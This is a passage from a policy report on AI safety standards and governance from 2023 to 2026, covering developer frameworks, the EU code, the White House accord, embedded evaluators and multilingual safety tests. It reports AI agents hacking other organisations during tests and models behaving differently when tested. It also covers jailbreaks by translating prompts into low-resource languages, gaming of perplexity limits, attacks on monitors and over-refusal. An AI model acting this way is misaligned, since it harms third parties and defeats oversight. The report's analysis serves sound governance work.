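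OpenAI, by contrast, was largely absent, as were several other developers of advanced AI. These companies had no tradition of taking part in standards work, and unlike phone makers, they did not need a common standard for their products to work. Their absence makes it harder for committees to learn how the newest models behave. It also gives established technology companies more influence over the standards, even if other companies build the systems that pose the greatest risks.

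### Should formal bodies leave testing to others?

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise settled matters, especially management procedures, and leave the newest technical problems to faster organisations. Under their proposal, a formal standard might require a developer to test for harmful bias, while an AI safety institute or a consortium such as MLCommons supplied and updated the test. They oppose leaving everything to consortia, because companies have too little reason to write strict safety rules without outside pressure. They also doubt that formal bodies can speed up, since shortcuts would weaken the consensus that gives their standards authority.

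Later events in Europe support much of this. JTC 21 finished a management standard first and took longer over risk and cybersecurity. When CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work, they lost the cooperation of ISO and IEC on two standards, which is the kind of setback Roberts and Ziosi predicted. This is only one case, and the European committee faced an unusually large task, so other shortcuts may not have the same effect.

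One weakness of their division of labour is that whoever writes the test largely decides what the standard requires. If a formal standard says only that a model must pass a "suitable" safety test, and a consortium of developers supplies the test, the developers can make compliance easier without changing the standard. The risk is smaller if a government institute writes the test, but a country that voted for the formal standard may have no say in what that institute measures. The arrangement would work better if the formal body also set conditions for the testers, such as independence from the developers and a duty to explain changes.

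Formal bodies are also drafting test methods. SC 42 has a draft on using statistics to assess whether neural networks remain reliable when their inputs vary, and another on evaluating systems that process language. JTC 21 has a draft on evaluating computer vision systems. These documents explain how to choose, run and interpret tests, so they may remain useful after a particular set of test questions becomes too easy. For example, a rule that testers must report their sample size and margin of error applies to any model.

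The IEC's work on measuring phones' radio emissions shows that a formal body can handle measurement when the science is mature. Engineers can measure radio energy and repeat the result in another laboratory. Researchers cannot yet do the same for many dangers of frontier AI. A model may detect that it is being tested, or a new way of prompting it may reveal abilities that earlier testers missed.

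Dividing the work according to how reliable a test is therefore makes more sense than keeping formal bodies out of testing. A safety institute could develop a new test and revise it quickly as experts learn what it misses. Once different laboratories could get the same result, and that result predicted how models behaved in use, a formal body could turn the method into a standard. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between formal bodies and AI safety institutes appeared weak, so even a reliable test might not reach the committees that could give it legal force.

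## Developers and governments write working rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Developers and governments have written rules for frontier AI that formal standards do not provide. JTC 21 is not writing standards for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train, and ISO's certificate does not limit what a model may do. Developers and governments chose documents they could finish in months, including company safety frameworks, a European code of practice and several voluntary pledges. These cover dangers that the formal committees have barely addressed, such as models helping people make weapons. But a company can withdraw from or rewrite most of them with few consequences.

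### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for deciding when a model needs stronger protection or is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared the frameworks to identify what they have in common.

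A typical framework has three parts. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model has that ability. If it does, or if the tests can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

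Suppose volunteers planning a mock weapons project get 20% of the steps right with only the internet, while a second group gets 50% right with the model. The second group is 2.5 times as successful. Under a company framework, the developer decides whether that is dangerous or whether the threshold should be 2 or 5. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the company's threshold for weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

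An informed outsider can interpret the same evidence differently from the developer. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

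Developers can also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics faulted it for this in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it still allows them to weaken their frameworks.

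### Shared guidance and shared tests

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes it as a small alliance of leading developers that identifies best practices. The Forum's reports cover topics such as how to set thresholds and assess dangerous abilities. They help companies compare methods but leave each company to choose its own limits.

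MLCommons, a consortium with a wider membership, publishes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret. The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000, while the middle grade requires only that the chatbot do about as well as a reference group of existing models.

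A customer can therefore get a number from MLCommons that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide. But that number measures how a chatbot answers alarming questions, and it is little help in predicting what an AI agent will do during a long task with access to other computers. Agents caused the incidents that worried governments most in 2026.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Because no harmonised standard covered these duties, the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. The experts received comments from roughly 1,000 participants and published the code in July 2025. Writing it took about ten months, compared with at least 18 months for an ISO standard.

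The code's safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks but leaves developers less freedom. A developer must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides how much risk it will accept but must state that level in advance. It must also report its assessment to the Commission's AI Office, notify the office of serious incidents and normally use independent external evaluators.

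Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, though the code does not give it the full presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. From August 2026, the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

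### Government testing institutes

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institutes test models, often before release, and publish methods and software that other testers can use. In November 2024 ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results. A formal body would need to know this before turning a test into a standard.

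The word "safety" no longer appears in any of the three names, but the larger limitation is that the British and American institutes depend on developers' cooperation. An American order of June 2026 did not change this. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, but that the government gained no power to approve or block a release.

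### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their AI systems had hacked other organisations during what should have been controlled tests. On 21 September, over 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration supporting compulsory tests and independent reviews for the most advanced models. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

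Eight days later, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text and circulated it before the lunch where the signatories agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended, but neither company signed.

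The accord is under 400 words long and has four voluntary steps:

1. Companies adopt "robust internal controls" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team monitors whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the reports from both.

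Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It leaves room to turn its steps into law "over time". The companies had already taken or promised some of those steps, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework, but the accord does not require any company to inspect another.

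A White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its meeting the task force told companies to report incidents promptly, planned a system for receiving those reports and commissioned a study of AI risks. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

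The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold its first board review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. Because the minimum standards are internal, each of the six companies could also adopt a different minimum.

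The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who do the work badly for less. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits, so stricter entry rules could bring them business. Their concern is still valid, because if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody specifies what an audit must include, the cheapest and most lenient firm has an advantage.

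### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger may depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo sells its expertise in such evaluations, but the hacking incidents support its argument because they happened during development.

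Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Both promises came before the White House accord.

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

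The first results showed how much this right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and many safety findings will raise it, because a detailed account of what a model can do often reveals how its developer achieved it. METR could still disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

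OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a defined task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also has the right to disclose the limits it worked under.

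NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If the company now measures itself against the accord, it has an easier target, because the accord is vague.

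Some critics doubt that even full access would be enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

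The ties are a fair reason for caution, but METR's published work looks independent. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed how much was redacted. One of its employees also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish its conclusions but can't make Anthropic act on them, whereas a bank supervisor who finds a problem can call on a regulator with legal powers.

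### The Paris Call, capability limits and Congress

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed a broader pledge obtained by France, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies can choose which promises to make. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Microsoft has signed only the Paris Call.

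Three weeks later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they proposed to measure ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

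To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigns to each next word in the text. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). If the model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value developers agree not to go below without further safeguards.

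Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Unlike with most tests, developers would have an incentive to make a model look worse than it is, for instance by training it to predict the test text badly. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. That can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

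Perplexity has the advantage that two laboratories using the same model and text will get the same number, as they would when measuring a phone's radio emissions. But the limits on those emissions are based on an estimate of harm, whereas nobody has shown at what perplexity a model becomes able to help make a weapon or escape control.

Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary promises with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

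| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

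None has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Such a law becomes more likely when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but it would still need Trump's signature.

### The operators' promise of 1987

The White House accord and the GSM memorandum were both made at short notice by companies or state enterprises with a stake in the result, and both relied on their signatories to keep their word. GSM equipment was on sale within five years of the memorandum. The table compares the memorandum with the newer arrangements.

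| | Who signs | What they promise | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM memorandum, 1987 | 15 network operators | To use the common standard in their next networks and open them in 1991 | Anyone who can see whether a network is on air | No roaming partners, dearer equipment, and no use of the reserved frequencies for a rival system |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers that choose to | To assess four named risks, use outside evaluators and report incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
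| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | To adopt controls, hire an auditor and hold board reviews | Auditors the companies choose, and their own boards | No stated penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | A developer and each evaluator | Access and a right to publish, within limits | The evaluators | Bad publicity if they leave or complain |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Outside testers, where companies use them | Bad publicity |

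The GSM operators were buyers, so manufacturers had to follow the standard or lose the sale. The companies that signed the White House accord are mainly sellers, and they promised to supervise themselves. No large customer promised to refuse models that lacked a satisfactory audit. Microsoft and Amazon were better placed than most to make that promise, because they sell other developers' models to businesses through their cloud services. Nvidia, which also signed, supplies chips that the others need, but it did not offer to withhold them from a company that skips its audit.

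An operator's promise to open a network was also easy to check, and everyone could see that most networks opened late. A developer's "robust internal controls" can exist on paper for years before an accident shows that they don't work. Operators also wanted each other to keep the promise, because a customer could roam only onto networks that had been built. A developer gains little from another developer's audit unless an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry.

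A company that breaks the accord may still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Mueller and Yoo explain that the FTC can act against companies that mislead the public, and that it has already done so over exaggerated claims about AI. A company that announced an audit and never held one might face such a case. The FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). But the FTC would have to prove that a promise was specific enough to break, and little of the accord's wording is that specific.

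### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, would keep government largely in this supporting role. They want private bodies to write AI standards through open procedures and consensus, while government enforces companies' commitments and prevents anticompetitive conduct. They call this a "second-best" solution and compare it with regulation as it works in practice rather than with an ideal regulator.

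They argue that when several private standards exist, users can pick the one that works best, as they picked Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to home networks. A mistaken legal requirement, by contrast, binds everyone until the legislature corrects it. They add that private bodies can draw on engineers whom governments can't afford, since new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, and that private standards can apply across borders without a treaty.

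Their best evidence is that AI has changed faster than the rules written for it. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that each AI system would have one purpose, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mueller and Yoo correctly predicted that better training methods would make such thresholds obsolete. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less computing power than that. SB 53, the later California law, uses the same threshold.

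But a process that involves government can also be fast. The Commission's experts wrote the code of practice in ten months, and it is the only arrangement in the table that carries a fine. Private bodies can also move too soon. Mueller and Yoo themselves recall that ISO designed elaborate network standards in the 1980s before engineers knew what would work, and that those standards lost to the simpler internet protocols.

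The more serious objection is that companies have little reason to be strict about harm to other people. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards, such as those against bias, cost a company money without immediate benefit, and that companies might favour whichever body writes the weakest rules. They offer three answers.

The threat of regulation may lead companies to adopt strict standards so that legislators don't impose stricter ones. The White House accord fits this pattern. It followed the hacking incidents and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (cited in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But the threat produced only a page of general promises. Companies need to offer only enough to make a law unlikely, which may be much less than safety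 requires.

Under existing law, people injured by an AI system can sue, and a court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to follow good standards, but the incentive is weaker for harms that are hard to trace and for disasters so large that the developer could not pay for the damage.

If civil society groups and academics wrote a stricter standard, companies that chose a weaker one would risk a public backlash. This would work only if someone paid for the stricter standard and the public noticed the difference. Mobile customers did not notice for more than 20 years that GEA-1 had been weakened.

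The first two answers rely on legislatures and courts, so they support government-backed private standards more than purely private ones. Mueller and Yoo also recommend concrete requirements that an outsider can verify, written in a process open to everyone affected. The White House accord is a poor example of this, since one company's chief executive drafted it and the others signed it at lunch.

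Mueller and Yoo also propose requiring each group of stakeholders to agree separately, to stop industry from dominating a standards body. Without this rule, a committee can declare consensus over the objections of civil society groups if they make up 15% of the participants. The rule would let those groups veto a weak standard, but it would also let developers block a strict one, as they could under 3GPP's voting rule.

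## Whose risks AI safety standards cover

Frontier developers and a few governments wrote most of the working rules for advanced AI, and those rules focus on weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Governments in the Global South have reason to fear these dangers too, but their policy documents give more space to discrimination, jobs and dependence on technology built elsewhere. Researchers have also found that some models are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Bengali than in English.

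### Five documents compared

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, ISO/IEC 42001, MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and the African Union's policy documents on AI. The last column draws on the results of *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), which analysed 327 AI policy documents from four international forums, 99 of them from the African Union. "Yes" means a document names the risk as one to address, "partly" that it covers one aspect of it, and "no" that the risk is not among its main concerns.

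| Risk | OpenAI framework | EU code | ISO/IEC 42001 | AILuminate | African Union documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Loss of human control | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Discrimination | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Failures in less-resourced languages | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Harm to workers | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
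| Dependence on foreign suppliers | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Several of the "partly" entries are generous. The EU code calls for developers to look for risks beyond the four it names, and mentions discrimination as an example, but sets no specific duty. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company is meant to consider its effects on society, which can include fairness and employment, and to manage its own suppliers, but the standard does not cover a whole country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi note that ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk, has provisions on harmful bias. AILuminate tests whether a chatbot writes hateful text, but not whether a hiring tool discriminates against women. The African Union wants training data that reflect African cultures. Such data could improve how models handle African languages, but asking for them does not create a safety test.

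The documents also differ in force. OpenAI's framework and the EU code tell developers to test a model before releasing it, while the African Union's documents set goals for governments. So the risks in the lower half of the table appear mostly in texts that no developer has to follow.

### Safety in other languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and most of the examples they use are in English. A model may then understand a request in another language well enough to answer it without recognising that it should refuse.

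The best-known evidence dates from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous English requests into low-resource languages, which have little training data, and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that the share getting past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for any single language was lower. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that ordinary users were also at risk. Even when no one tried to trick the model, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

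The leading developers have since largely closed this gap, at least on translated tests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated Deng's test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, an average gap of 2.3 percentage points. If language made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap was no more than one point in either direction for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so some of the other models must have had gaps larger than 2.3 points.

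Smaller open models are among those that still show a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a single good computer, with 75 prompts in English and in each of five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. The rate of unsafe answers in those languages ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

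If language made no difference, there would be only about a 0.13% chance that all 35 unsafe answers were in languages other than English. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same 75 prompts appeared in every language and a badly worded one could fail in all five. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe answers in English could also be as high as 4%. A small AI model graded the answers, and no native speakers checked its grades.

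These weaknesses matter because poorer countries may come to rely on open models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts from all regions, advises that countries need not build frontier models and can adapt open ones to local needs, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The advice makes sense on cost, but a health ministry that adapts a small open model may get weaker safeguards than an OpenAI customer gets, and it would have to find and fix the failures itself.

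Safety can vary widely between developers' models. *IndicSafe* (2026) gave each of ten models 6,000 culturally specific prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Overall, 18.7% of the answers were unsafe, but the rate was 49.5% for the Chinese model Qwen and 45.5% for the French model Mistral, while 84% of Grok-3's answers were safe. Some models also refused too often. Claude Sonnet declined 27% of the prompts, which prevents some unsafe answers but also withholds useful ones.

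Other research examines models' internal activity, which shows a recognisable pattern when a model refuses a harmful request in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for this pattern when models received harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, the pattern was less than 10% as strong as in English. This suggests that safety training barely carried over to those languages, but a model might also refuse through some other internal process, so measuring the pattern can't replace counting unsafe answers.

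### The quality of the tests

The tests are also weaker outside English. A model that writes broken Hausa may fail to give dangerous instructions because it can't write any instructions, and a test would record it as safe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this by measuring which of two prepared answers a model gives a higher probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. But this method doesn't show what the model would write for a user.

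Refusal counts can also be misleading. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, describes a study of 12 Indian languages in which asking for answers in a rigid computer format led to more refusals but did not prevent attacks from succeeding.

Developers increasingly use other AI models, called guard models, to screen prompts and answers. One covers 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, but much of the non-English training data for such tools is machine-translated English. Translated data can carry over English ideas of what is harmful and miss local insults or threats. Models also behave unsafely more often when a user mixes two languages in one message, as many multilingual people do every day.

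AI safety institutes have started to test safeguards in different languages. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The participants, who included Kenya, Japan and Britain, translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and had both an AI model and human reviewers grade the answers. The safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. A laboratory that used only an AI grader could therefore get a different result from one that employed native speakers, even with identical prompts.

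Customers can't easily see this. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice in Twi doesn't know what it would have answered in English, just as mobile customers outside Europe couldn't tell that their network was using a weaker cipher.

### Who sits on the committees

Countries where people speak these languages could ask for better tests in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. It had 45 participating and 25 observing members when Roberts and Ziosi studied it, and has grown since. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. But others said that richer countries sent much larger and more active delegations, and that members from the Global South often abstained because they had been unable to keep up with the work.

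Members that abstain give up their own power to block a standard and make it easier for others to block one. Under ISO's rules, a draft standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, and abstentions don't count. If all 45 participating members voted, 12 could defeat a draft. A group of 15 poorer members could therefore block a standard that ignored their languages. If they abstained instead, eight of the remaining 30 members could block a draft that the 15 needed.

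Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for participants from the Global South and for academics. Newcomers take so long to learn the work that a grant for one meeting achieves little. National standards bodies have also asked a wider public to comment on drafts. Some civil society groups doubt that this gives them any real influence, and JTC 21's experience with late comments supports that doubt.

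Participation is even narrower outside the formal bodies. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body's report, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Most countries therefore had no part in the agreements where frontier AI gets the most attention, though they may still have a say in ITU or SC 42, which the count leaves out.

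### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, partly to fill this gap. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also announced a global fund for AI, a network for building skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

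Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the UN's discussions on AI safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written in September, they called for independent testing before release, published safety procedures, and incident reporting. They want a trust fund to pay for poorer participants, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. They also want a formal way to get evidence from the scientific panel on AI to negotiators before the next session in May.

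Their most ambitious proposal is a common baseline for safety that combines existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the commitments developers made in Seoul, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and standards from ISO. This would be much faster than starting again, and it would bring ethics and frontier safety into one document. But it would also omit what those texts omit. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own limits on severe risks, and UNESCO's text covers discrimination and labour only in general terms, so combining them would not produce, for example, a safety test in Hausa.

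Another reason for caution is that, according to UN India's *AI explained*, more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of guidelines already exist and hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The American government planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

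The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models (GPUs) so every country would have a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

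Shared chips would help a university in Nairobi or Kingston test and adapt open models, but they wouldn't let it fully examine a closed model, which only the developer can do. Chips also may not be the scarcest resource. The UN's scientific panel found that investment is lowest in data, even though good data can be reused the most, and that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing power. A region that bought chips but didn't pay native speakers to write and grade test questions still wouldn't know whether a model was safe in its languages.

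Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. The call from Bridgetown was only for them to "begin discussions". Gill had said in advance that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

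The UN chief's outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't afford to apply them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Countries with very different priorities can support it because it covers how to manage risks but not which ones, though they will have to choose the risks when they write the tests.

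### The case for putting catastrophe first

The argument for prioritizing extreme risks starts from the fact that the harm would spread beyond where the model was built. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations scientific panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions behind the incident: a goal the developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It warns that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

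Poor countries could suffer most from such a failure. A cyberattack that a large London bank could contain within hours could shut down a small country's only payment system for weeks. An engineered disease would do more damage where there are few hospitals. On this view, a strict safety test in California protects people in Malawi, whether or not Malawi helped write it.

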